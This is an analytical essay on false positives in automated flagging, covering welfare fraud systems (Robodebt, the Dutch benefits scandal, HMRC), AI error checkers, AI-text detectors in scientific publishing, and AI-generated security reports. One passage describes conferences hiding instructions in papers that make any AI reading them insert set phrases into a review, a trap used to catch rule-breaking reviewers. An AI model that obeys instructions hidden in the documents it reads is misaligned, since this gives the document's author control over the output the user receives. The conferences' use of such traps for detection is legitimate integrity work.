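The Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt relied on simple division. People on social security declared their income every fortnight, while the tax office held totals for longer periods. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government's system spread each person's tax-office total evenly over the fortnights and treated any difference from their declared income as a possible overpayment, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) sets out.

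Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for each of its 26 fortnights, so the system would wrongly find A$13,000 of undeclared earnings for the second half. Errors were most likely for people with casual or irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

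Before Robodebt, the government did more of the checking itself. Compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from employers, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), as quoted by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, recipients had to contradict the figure themselves or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty.

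The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some may have owed money, but averaging couldn't show who. About 88% of the people charged paid at least part of a debt that the government couldn't justify, so payment is no better than silence as evidence that a flag was right. In objections to the settlement, people described hardship, anxiety and shame, and one mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded payment of a debt she says he did not owe.

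The government withdrew the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million in a settlement in 2021. The court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed sum should get it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

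The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is the sum of the two settlements, including their costs, and the A$1.763 billion of withdrawn debts, so it seems to count money that the government never had a right to. The settlements alone come to about A$660 million, in addition to the recovered money the government had to give back.

### Machine learning in the Dutch benefits scandal

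The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a machine-learning model trained on past applications to score the risk of new ones, and sent the riskiest to an official for checking. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The official saw the high score but not the reasons for it, and the parents had to produce evidence of their childcare costs, often without finding out what was missing.

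The consequences came from a fixed rule under which, until 2019, the authority generally demanded back a whole year's benefit when parents couldn't account for a small part of their costs. This could mean repaying tens of thousands of euros. If the authority also decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused them a normal repayment plan. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

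The number of victims is a poor measure of the model's precision, because many parents came under suspicion when investigators, rather than the model, treated everyone who used a particular childcare agency as a possible fraudster. A better model might have sent fewer innocent families for checking, but those it did send would still have faced ruin over a missing receipt. Changing the repayment rule would probably have helped more.

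### Britain's suspension of child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who usually lose it if they move abroad. In August 2025 it began using Home Office travel records to find claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. By October it had stopped payments to 23,794 of them, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC told them by letter and gave them a month to prove that they still lived in Britain.

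The records covered only flights, and they showed who had planned to travel, whether or not they went. A family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have emigrated. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

HMRC knew that the data had such gaps. During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked each claimant against payroll tax records and removed anyone still working in Britain. Those staff weren't available for the full scheme, so HMRC used temporary workers. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in late October, the check cleared 5,327 claimants. HMRC had already asked all of them to prove something that was in its own records.

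Proving it could be hard work. HMRC sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and asked for evidence that included letters from schools and doctors. In its assessment before the scheme, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, but by February it had handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme.

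HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave Parliament the latest results in a letter of 2 September. They allow several estimates of precision.

| Cases | Flagged | Ineligible | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases closed by late July 2026 | 23,700 | 9,300 | 39% |
| Northern Ireland | 826 | 82 | 10% |
| Everywhere else | about 22,900 | about 9,200 | 40% |
| All, leaving out people the payroll check cleared | about 18,400 | 9,300 | 51% |
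| All, if the 5,600 people who hadn't replied by January were eligible | 23,700 | 3,700 | 16% |

Many people in Northern Ireland fly out of the United Kingdom and return through Dublin and across the land border, so the flight data made it look as if they had never come back. HMRC could have found this out by checking a small sample from each part of the country before it stopped any payments.

The last row matters because HMRC ended the benefit of people who didn't respond. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that in January it treated about 5,600 of them as having left the country. By the end of December HMRC had closed 13,800 cases and found only 8% of the claimants ineligible. Two months later the share was 41%, probably in large part because the deadlines had passed. Many of those who didn't respond must really have emigrated,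 so 16% is too low. On the other hand, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and may have cleared some who weren't eligible.

Treating silence as proof also makes a bad system look better. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 400 of them correctly. If 80% of the innocent ones reply and clear their names, the agency counts 520 "confirmed" cases and reports a precision of 52%. If its letters are so confusing that only half of the innocent ones reply, it counts 700 and reports 70%. The true precision is 40% in both cases. An agency could check its figure by telephoning or visiting a random sample of the people who didn't answer.

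HMRC backdated the payments of families it found eligible. By April it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. It cited the low number of complaints as a sign of how claimants had fared, but people who have just answered 70 questions may be reluctant to complete a complaint form as well.

### Who has to answer under the law

HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because its staff stopped each payment by hand. This matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person get a human review, give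 their side and contest the result.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud flag could be an automated decision if staff almost always act on it.

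HMRC's checks before it opened an enquiry removed only 5% of the claimants matched in the Home Office data, so its staff seem to have relied heavily on the match. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, and Parliament has since rewritten Britain's version of Article 22. But any deployer can measure how often its reviewers reject a flag. If they reject 5% of flags when 60% are wrong, they catch at most one in twelve of the wrong flags.

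Even where Article 22 applies, the flagged person usually has to act first, and the article doesn't settle what happens if neither side can prove its case. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act does settle this. A credit bureau must investigate a disputed entry free of charge, normally within 30 days. It asks the lender or other company that supplied the information, and if it can't verify the entry, it has to delete or correct it. A company that doesn't respond therefore loses the dispute. In Michigan, claimants lost if they didn't respond, although the agency was making the accusation and was better able to check it.

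The American rule has weaknesses too. People have to notice a mistake before they can dispute it, and a bureau may accept whatever the lender replies. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Experian, one of the three big bureaus, alleging that its investigations were a sham. Still, the rule puts little burden on an honest lender, which should have records to support a true entry.

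A benefits agency couldn't copy the rule exactly. Claimants hold most of the evidence on some questions, such as where a family has been living, and someone who has emigrated could keep the money by ignoring every letter. In such cases the agency can reasonably ask the claimant, once it has checked its own records. But an accusation of fraud requires evidence of what the person intended, and an unanswered questionnaire provides almost none.

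### Fraud has victims too

Those who act quickly on weak flags can reply that fraud also harms innocent people. A fraudulent payment that a bank lets through may empty somebody's account, and a bank that refuses a card is often trying to protect the cardholder. Public agencies also have losses to prevent. HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to fraud and error in child benefit in 2024–25. When Michigan commissioned MiDAS, its unemployment agency owed the federal government billions of dollars after the recession, and auditors thought it might have overlooked millions in overpayments.

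This argument can be strong, as the British scheme shows. HMRC estimates that the first 23,794 enquiries saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant. At a precision of 39%, the savings outweigh the harm unless a wrongful suspension does more than about £4,000 of damage to a family on average. The average damage was probably lower because families got the money back, though HMRC can't say how long they waited on average. If many of the claimants who didn't reply were eligible, the figures for savings and precision are too high, but the savings might still outweigh the harm.

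HMRC also had a fair point when it compared the scheme with asking every family to confirm its eligibility regularly. If that took each family ten minutes, 6.9 million families would spend 1.15 million hours. If each of the 14,400 wrongly suspended families spent five hours sorting out the mistake, they would spend 72,000 hours. But those families also lost money that some of them needed that week, and HMRC could have avoided most of this without questioning every family.

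HMRC only had to ask claimants before stopping their payments. Waiting a month would have cost about £118 to £196 for each ineligible claimant with one or two children. For 9,300 claimants, that is £1.1 million to £1.8 million, or 2–3% of the savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money. Most of the 14,400 eligible families would have kept their income while they answered.

Acting on a flag before checking it does not always save public money either. Australia had to refund what it collected through Robodebt, and the settlements and their costs came to almost as much again. A bank has a better case for acting first when a customer is about to send savings to a fraudster, because the money may be gone within minutes. Child benefit is paid in small, regular sums, so a few more weeks of it rarely make much difference to the state.

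HMRC changed its procedure in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, gives people at least a month to reply before it stops any payment, and excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries had found an ineligible claimant. That share could still change considerably, because the other 3,400 or so include people who have not yet replied.

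## Flagging papers, reviews and authors in scientific publishing

Scientific journals and conferences rely on researchers to check each other's papers, mostly without pay. These reviewers now get many more papers to read, some largely written by AI. Conference organisers also ask them to judge whether software has correctly flagged an author for inventing a reference or letting a chatbot write the text. Other AI tools search papers for mistakes. An author usually loses only a little time to a false report of a mistake, but can lose a publication over a false accusation of cheating.

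### Searching papers for mistakes

Software was reporting mistakes in papers long before chatbots. In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a researcher at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, ran a program called statcheck on about 50,000 psychology papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Statcheck recalculates p-values, a measure of statistical significance, from the other numbers printed beside them and flags any that don't match. Many authors learned of the check from an automatic email, and even papers with no apparent errors got a public report. Statcheck could flag a legitimate statistical correction as an error, and the author then had to reply in public to an unrequested report. The German Psychological Society objected to the postings.

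Newer tools can check reasoning as well as arithmetic. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One model searched for mistakes and a second tried to remove false flags. The researchers then checked 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They judged that only 86 of the 316 flags, or 27%, pointed to a mistake that might change a result or mislead a reader.

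The 60 papers were not a random sample, because the researchers chose only papers in which the tool had claimed to find a substantive mistake. Even so, 83% precision would suit most authors, who would get about five flags per paper and know their own work well enough to quickly recognise the one that was wrong. At the same precision, about 2,000 of the 11,650 flags across all 2,500 papers would be wrong. Posting every flag, as Hartgerink did, would have produced about 2,000 false public claims about other people's work. Bianchi and colleagues published only paraphrased examples.

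The tool also flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, so an editor can't tell good papers from bad by whether they were flagged. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three openly available models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". All three flagged most of the articles, and one flagged nearly all of them. A spot check found that some of the claimed errors were wrong and some were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. The number of articles flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal.

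Most benchmarks for these tools measure recall, since researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many a tool finds. Recall doesn't penalize false positives, so a tool could get a perfect score by objecting to every sentence. Bianchi and colleagues' tool found 60% of 90 planted errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 713 cases in which the planted error undermines one of the paper's main claims. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 planted errors, and all the systems it tested had trouble noticing when something was missing from a paper. It cites a University of Chicago group whose best system found 71.6%, but acknowledges that its own results show nothing about false positives and that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones.

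### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text look for patterns of style that can also appear in human writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students. One detector wrongly labelled nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written. The detectors rarely mislabelled writing by native speakers.

The best detectors have improved a great deal, but choosing the wrong one is still risky. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) studied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, each paired with a professionally edited version. False positive rates on human-written text ranged from 0% to 100% across 13 detectors. The same edits raised the scores from some detectors and lowered them from others, so an author can't reliably avoid a false flag by hiring an editor or by doing without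 one.

The commercial detector Pangram makes very few mistakes on text written without AI. It flagged none of the research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). But after an AI lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38%. These flags are correct if the rule the author is accused of breaking forbids any use of AI, but they are false positives if it allows polishing.

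The same study ran AI-generated abstracts through software that rewrites text to look human. Pangram missed 19.4% of them before the rewriting and 98.5% afterwards. A detector with these results would flag many honest authors who tidied up their English and hardly any determined cheats.

Other tests of polished text are more favourable. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that detection software flagged about 3% of peer reviews that people had written and AI had polished. The reviews were longer than an abstract, and the study may have defined a flag more strictly. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero seldom labels a human essay "AI", but its false positive rate rises about tenfold if a university also counts "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as flags.

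If a conference runs a detector with a 1% false positive rate on 20,000 papers, it will make up to 200 wrong accusations, or 160 if a fifth of the papers break the rules. If all 200 fall on the 4,000 authors who write in a second language, the false positive rate for that group is 5%. If 5,000 authors used AI only for polishing, which the rules allow, and the detector flags 10% of their papers and 1% of the rest, the number of wrong accusations rises to 650.

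### What conferences did with the flags

The organisers of three large machine-learning conferences in 2026 relied on software to very different degrees. ICLR used detectors only to choose papers for a closer look. Because detectors can produce false positives, it rejected a paper only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This protects authors but gives senior reviewers more work.

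ICML checked whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were using it anyway. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers hid an instruction in each paper, invisible to people, that told any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of choosing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. Someone also read every flagged review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

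The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. A text detector with a 1% false positive rate, run on all the reviews, could have wrongly flagged about as many. The trap has low recall because it catches only people who paste a paper into a chatbot and copy out the answer. ICML then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers it caught. The flags were almost certainly correct, but many of those papers presumably had co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews.

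NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers, but used more ordinary phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) gives the example "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, found the hidden text in a paper and rejected it, wrongly thinking its authors had planted the instruction to get a better review. He changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but reviewers who don't ask won't get that message.

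The organisers of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, relied most on a detector. Their rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They used Pangram to calculate what share of each paper's passages looked AI-written. In June, they rejected 178 of about 970 submissions without a normal right of appeal and required authors to prove that another 123 had followed the rules (NeurIPS, 2026).

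| Share of passages flagged | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo submissions, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Authors must supply evidence | 123 |

The organisers tested Pangram more carefully than is usual for such decisions. They ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and all scored below 50%. By the Wilson formula, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2.4%, or about 23 papers in this track. If all 23 were among the 178 rejected, precision would be 87%, too low for a sanction without appeal. Pangram's audits put the rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most one paper.

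There is much less evidence on permitted AI use. The organisers had AI edit passages from ten papers in permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none of them, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 28%. A whole paper is less likely to be wrongly flagged than a single passage, because many passages would have to be wrongly flagged at once, but this assumes that the mistakes are independent. An author who polishes every paragraph with the same tool might see the same mistake in all of them.

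Two of the conditions could make a false positive worse. An author who wrote without AI and truthfully declared it would face rejection at a threshold of 50% instead of 90%. One rejection also lowered the threshold for the same author's other papers, so one false positive could lead to another.

The organisers argue that submitting AI-written text "externalises the cost of verifying that work, imposing it on reviewers", and that the research community shouldn't have to spend effort drawing fine distinctions between careful and careless use. They therefore asked the 123 groups of authors for an online version history showing the paper before and after its main AI edits. Authors who had used AI responsibly but kept no drafts would struggle to supply this, and those who hadn't used AI would have no such edits to show, though the organisers said they might accept equivalent evidence.

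### Invented references

An invented reference is better evidence than a writing style, because someone can look for the cited work and fail to find it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites an audit of biomedical papers in which the share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Badalova and Mayr tested five free checking tools on 104 references, 71 sound and 33 invented or faulty.

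| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The tools often misread references in PDF files or searched databases that didn't include the work. The three test documents may have been unusually difficult, but they also contained far more bad references than most papers. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 0.39% of references in 2025 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, were invented. At that rate, and with RefChecker's recall and false positive rate from this test, only about one in 135 of its flags would point to an invented reference, though some others would point to real mistakes.

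People also mistake genuine references for invented ones until they look more closely. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, found that many references that first seemed invented were valid variants, likely human errors or mismatches in a publisher's database.

In 2026 ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers for non-existent references after senior reviewers had confirmed each automatic flag. The conference had already accepted the papers, and some authors may have booked travel. The organisers said they regretted the wasted work of authors and reviewers. The conference's parent body later decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

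EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has harsher penalties. GPTZero, which supplies the checking software, says that one unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from the conference in 2026 and 2027. If a tool wrongly flagged only 1% of sound references, a far lower rate than any in the table, a paper with 40 sound references would still have a one in three chance of at least one false flag. Senior reviewers check the flags at EMNLP too, so an honest author who cites an obscure book could be penalised if a tired reviewer doesn't look hard enough for it.

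### A flood of papers

An author who submits a paper is claiming that it is worth reviewing, so a worthless paper wastes reviewers' time much as a false security report wastes a maintainer's. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that submissions to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 45,354 in 2025 to about 73,900 in 2026.

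Paper submissions are only partly comparable to security reports. A maintainer can often settle whether a bug exists by running the code, but reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is worth publishing, so nobody can calculate the precision of submissions. Reviewers can also reject a paper without finding out whether it is right, which is unfair to the author but rarely urgent, while an ignored vulnerability leaves users exposed. Many reviewers are also authors, and ICML requires some authors to review in return for submitting. Researchers as a group therefore do some of the extra reviewing their submissions create, although those who submit the most papers may do little of it.

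arXiv doesn't referee papers, but volunteer moderators look at what comes in. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its monthly submissions as 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last figure came with almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. From 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

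Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). arXiv's limit of two submissions a month spares honest authors some of that delay, but a researcher who finishes three papers in October has to hold one back. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit, so a paper rejected by mistake uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. She also objects that the amount of science on record now depends on how much time volunteers have, which penalises people who use AI to do good research faster.

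The limit applies to the person who submits the paper, so large groups can avoid it by having co-authors take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) notes, but a researcher working alone can't.

Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The author cap may have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell.

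arXiv is much more careful about accusations. It can suspend authors for a year for submitting unchecked AI output, but its scientific director says this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as non-existent references or a chatbot's comments left in the text, CERN Courier (2026) reports. That should give the suspensions a high precision, while the limit affects everyone.

### Cheap writing and costly reading

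Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what happens when papers become easier to write but not to check. Each author has a reputation between 0 and 1, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Authors respond by writing more. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, and they can ignore each paper, check it or trust it unchecked. A correct paper is worth *V* to a reader who uses it, and a wrong one does damage *D*. Checking costs *v*, which rises with the number of papers because attention is limited.

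Checking a paper is better than ignoring it if the author's reputation is at least *v*/*V*, and better than trusting it if the reputation is below 1 − *v*/*D*. Readers therefore ignore the least reputable authors, trust the most reputable and check those in between. As writing gets cheaper, the group in between shrinks from both sides. The table shows this for Kuhle's illustrative case, in which a wrong paper does twice as much damage as a correct one does good. The first column is the cost of writing as a share of the lowest cost at which readers can still check everything.

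| Cost of writing | Ignored if reputation is | Checked if it is | Trusted if it is | Share of papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | Anything | – | 100% |
| 72% | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 | 73% |
| 27% | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 | 29% |
| 11% | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 | 12% |
| Nearly free | Below 0.67 | – | Above 0.67 | Nearly 0% |

In the last row, a newcomer's correct paper goes unread while a famous author's mistake goes unnoticed. Some evidence suggests that reviewers already judge papers partly by who wrote them. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only the junior co-author's name.

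Kuhle summarizes another 2026 model, by Bergstrom and Gross, in which reviewers instead spread their attention evenly over all papers. Reviews then become less reliable as submissions rise, and peer review can eventually collapse. Real conferences probably do some of both, since they assign reviewers to most papers regardless of reputation but reject some papers early.

Kuhle's model fits arXiv least well in assuming that ignoring a paper takes no attention, because a moderator has to look at a submission before dismissing it. The model also treats an author's reputation as fixed and known to every reader. Newcomers can earn a reputation, though only if someone reads their work.

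### Using AI to check papers

In Kuhle's model, AI can also make readers go back to checking newcomers and established authors, if it reduces the attention each check needs proportionally faster than it reduces the cost of writing. The best evidence that AI can help with checking comes from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into sections, has AI agents examine each one in depth, and combines their reports.

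Jayaram and colleagues, who work at Google, tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The tool found 26 of the errors (95% interval for recall: 74% to 96%), and a single query to the same underlying model found 16. The errors had got into published papers, so the tool might well have caught things reviewers missed. But the test didn't measure precision, the share of the tool's flags that were correct.

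There is indirect evidence of precision from two conferences, where Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before they submitted. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers, and 857 authors answered a survey, though they may have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't. Its comments were mostly or entirely factual according to 56% of respondents at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and 65% at ICML. More than 90% at both still found it helpful and would use it again. At STOC 12% said it had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix, as did 35% at ICML. Some authors also reported that it wrongly rejected valid proofs.

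Authors seem willing to accept many false comments because they can dismiss them quickly and a true one may save a paper. Reviewers are in a worse position. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests ten problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them is critical. Someone would have to check about 100 suggestions to find one critical error. An author might spend an afternoon on that to avoid a retraction, but a reviewer with six papers to read would not.

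Jayaram and colleagues suggest that arXiv could run such a tool on every submission. If it flagged as many problems per paper as Bianchi and colleagues' tool, September's submissions would have produced about 188,000 flags, 32,000 of them wrong. If authors privately received the flags on their own papers, they would see an average of less than one wrong flag per paper. Moderators would need about 15,700 hours a month to judge every flag at five minutes each.

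Ma doubts that better AI will be enough. A better writing tool lets one person produce many more papers, but a better checking tool still has to examine each one, and people who benefit from publishing many papers will keep submitting weak ones. Whether Ma or the optimists are right depends on how fast AI reduces the effort of writing a paper and of checking one, which nobody has measured.

Letting AI decide which papers to accept also risks making its mistakes the majority view. Suppose independent researchers answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and all papers copied from one AI share its answer. In Kuhle's model, the majority view in a large body of research is then reliable as long as copied papers make up less than 37.5% of it. If an AI referee rejects half of the papers that contradict it, that limit falls to about 17%. If it rejects more than three quarters, the majority view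 is wrong whenever the AI is, even when no author has used AI. Google's tool avoids this for now because it doesn't rate papers, and in both trials only the authors saw its comments.

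## Making the sender carry the cost

Authors who ran Google's tool on their own papers did the checking before anyone else had to read them. Most security reports still arrive unchecked. Software projects, AI companies, cities and lawmakers have all tried to make senders do that work, with very uneven results.

### Checks before sending

The Linux kernel has some of the most detailed rules. Its *Security bugs* documentation requires every report to include the affected version, a description of the problem, the conditions that trigger it and a reproducer. A sender who used AI must also test the reproducer, then propose and test a fix. Maintainers may ignore a report that doesn't meet these requirements, or drop one whose sender can't discuss it.

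Requiring a tested reproducer probably shifts the most work to the sender. Whoever ran the scan usually has the right version at hand, so trying the attack may take minutes, and an invented flaw like those in the SQLite advisories fails that test. But AI-generated reproducers can also be wrong, and maintainers rejected about a quarter of those in the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied.

The Linux kernel documentation also has a page for AI assistants, *AI Coding Assistants*, which tells them to discard any fix that doesn't work and to state what they couldn't build, test or reproduce. People often skip a project's rules, but an assistant can read them in seconds, so following them takes the sender very little effort.

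Tarreau proposed the AI rules on 26 April 2026, arguing that reports whose sender has verified the problem and the fix "typically meet quality standards". Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, approved them the next day (*Documentation*, 2026). Tarreau's claim about quality is a maintainer's impression, and careful people would probably have sent good reports anyway. A tested reproducer also does not prevent duplicates, which were Torvalds's main complaint about the security list three weeks later.

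curl's guide for senders makes similar requests. Stenberg, in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, also wants the first paragraph to be a short explanation, written by a person, of what is wrong and what harm it does. Senders who can't write one don't understand their own finding yet. An AI could write that paragraph too, so it only tests honest senders. Stenberg welcomes imperfect patches, since one that gets 80% of the way still saves time, and points out that a report without a reproducer leaves the receiver to write one.

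Anthropic met most of these requests in November, when it sent curl a reproducer with each of its 45 findings and a patch with many of them. The maintainers still confirmed only five vulnerabilities. The reproducers showed code misbehaving in 41 cases, but a reproducer can't show that the project regards a fault as a security problem. Stenberg writes that a few of the patches were almost exactly right, but that more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the faults were still pending when he published his account.

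The security company Trail of Bits goes further and offers finished code changes. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed changes by 22 June, of which maintainers had accepted 37. Its running tally, *Issues found*, lists 2,036 potential bugs, 1,357 of them confirmed, and 466 accepted fixes. So 23% of the reported bugs have an accepted fix, compared with about 12% of the reports Anthropic had sent by November. The comparison is loose because Trail of Bits chose different projects and includes ordinary bugs. One clear advantage of patches is that a machine can check part of them. curl runs about 200 automated jobs on each proposed change, and nobody has to read the change until it passes, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se.

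Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* proposes that senders also disclose the instructions they gave the AI, the model, the number of runs and whether anyone verified the result. This would help a maintainer judge how likely the claim is to be true, since someone who asked for anything alarming and ran the model 500 times would probably get an alarming result even if the code had no flaw. Disclosure takes senders little effort, but the maintainer still has to check the claim, and a sender can leave out the failed runs.

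Anthropic's disclosure policy promises maintainers a manageable pace. It also says that a person has generally confirmed each finding and that Anthropic will include a candidate patch where it has one. But it shortens the time maintainers get. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details of high and critical flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, instead of the present 90. It may allow another 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If the maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the time runs out.

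There is a good reason for shorter deadlines, which is that attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws. But shorter deadlines also take away a volunteer's main defence against doubtful reports, which is to leave them until there is time. Anthropic could keep both promises by starting each deadline only when the report's turn comes under the agreed pace, at least for flaws that nobody is exploiting.

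### Bounties, reputation and entry fees

curl's bounty paid an average of about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability. At a confirmed rate of 5%, a report picked at random earned its sender about $57, which is good pay for thirty seconds of generating text. Ending the bounty removed that income. Two weeks later Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were arriving, though some were still AI slop. He couldn't tell whether the missing money or the temporary move to GitHub had caused the drop, and by May reports were arriving faster than ever.

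Curl doesn't seem to have lost many real findings by ending its rewards. The team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as in the almost seven years when it paid for them. Better AI tools must explain most of the increase, so a project that AI can't search as easily might still need to pay.

HackerOne lowers a sender's reputation when a project rejects a report, but Stenberg found that a single rejection by one project is a very small nudge. Reputation also means little if a banned sender can open a new account. A platform can restrict new accounts, but that shuts out newcomers, as Node.js found. A milder rule would let each new account have only one report open at a time. An honest beginner would lose only some time, while someone with 55 fabricated reports would need 55 accounts to send them all at once.

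A deposit could make careless senders pay without a ban. Suppose a sender gains *R* from a confirmed report, in money or credit, and loses a deposit *D* if the receiver rejects it. Leaving aside the cost of writing the report, sending pays when

*p* > *D* / (*R* + *D*),

where *p* is the chance that the report is correct. To discourage reports with less than a 10% chance, which is about the lowest precision worth a receiver's time, the deposit has to be a ninth of the reward. That is $128 for curl's average bounty, but only $11 if the sender gets credit that is worth $100 to them. For a receiver near capacity, with a threshold of 30%, the deposits would be $493 and $43.

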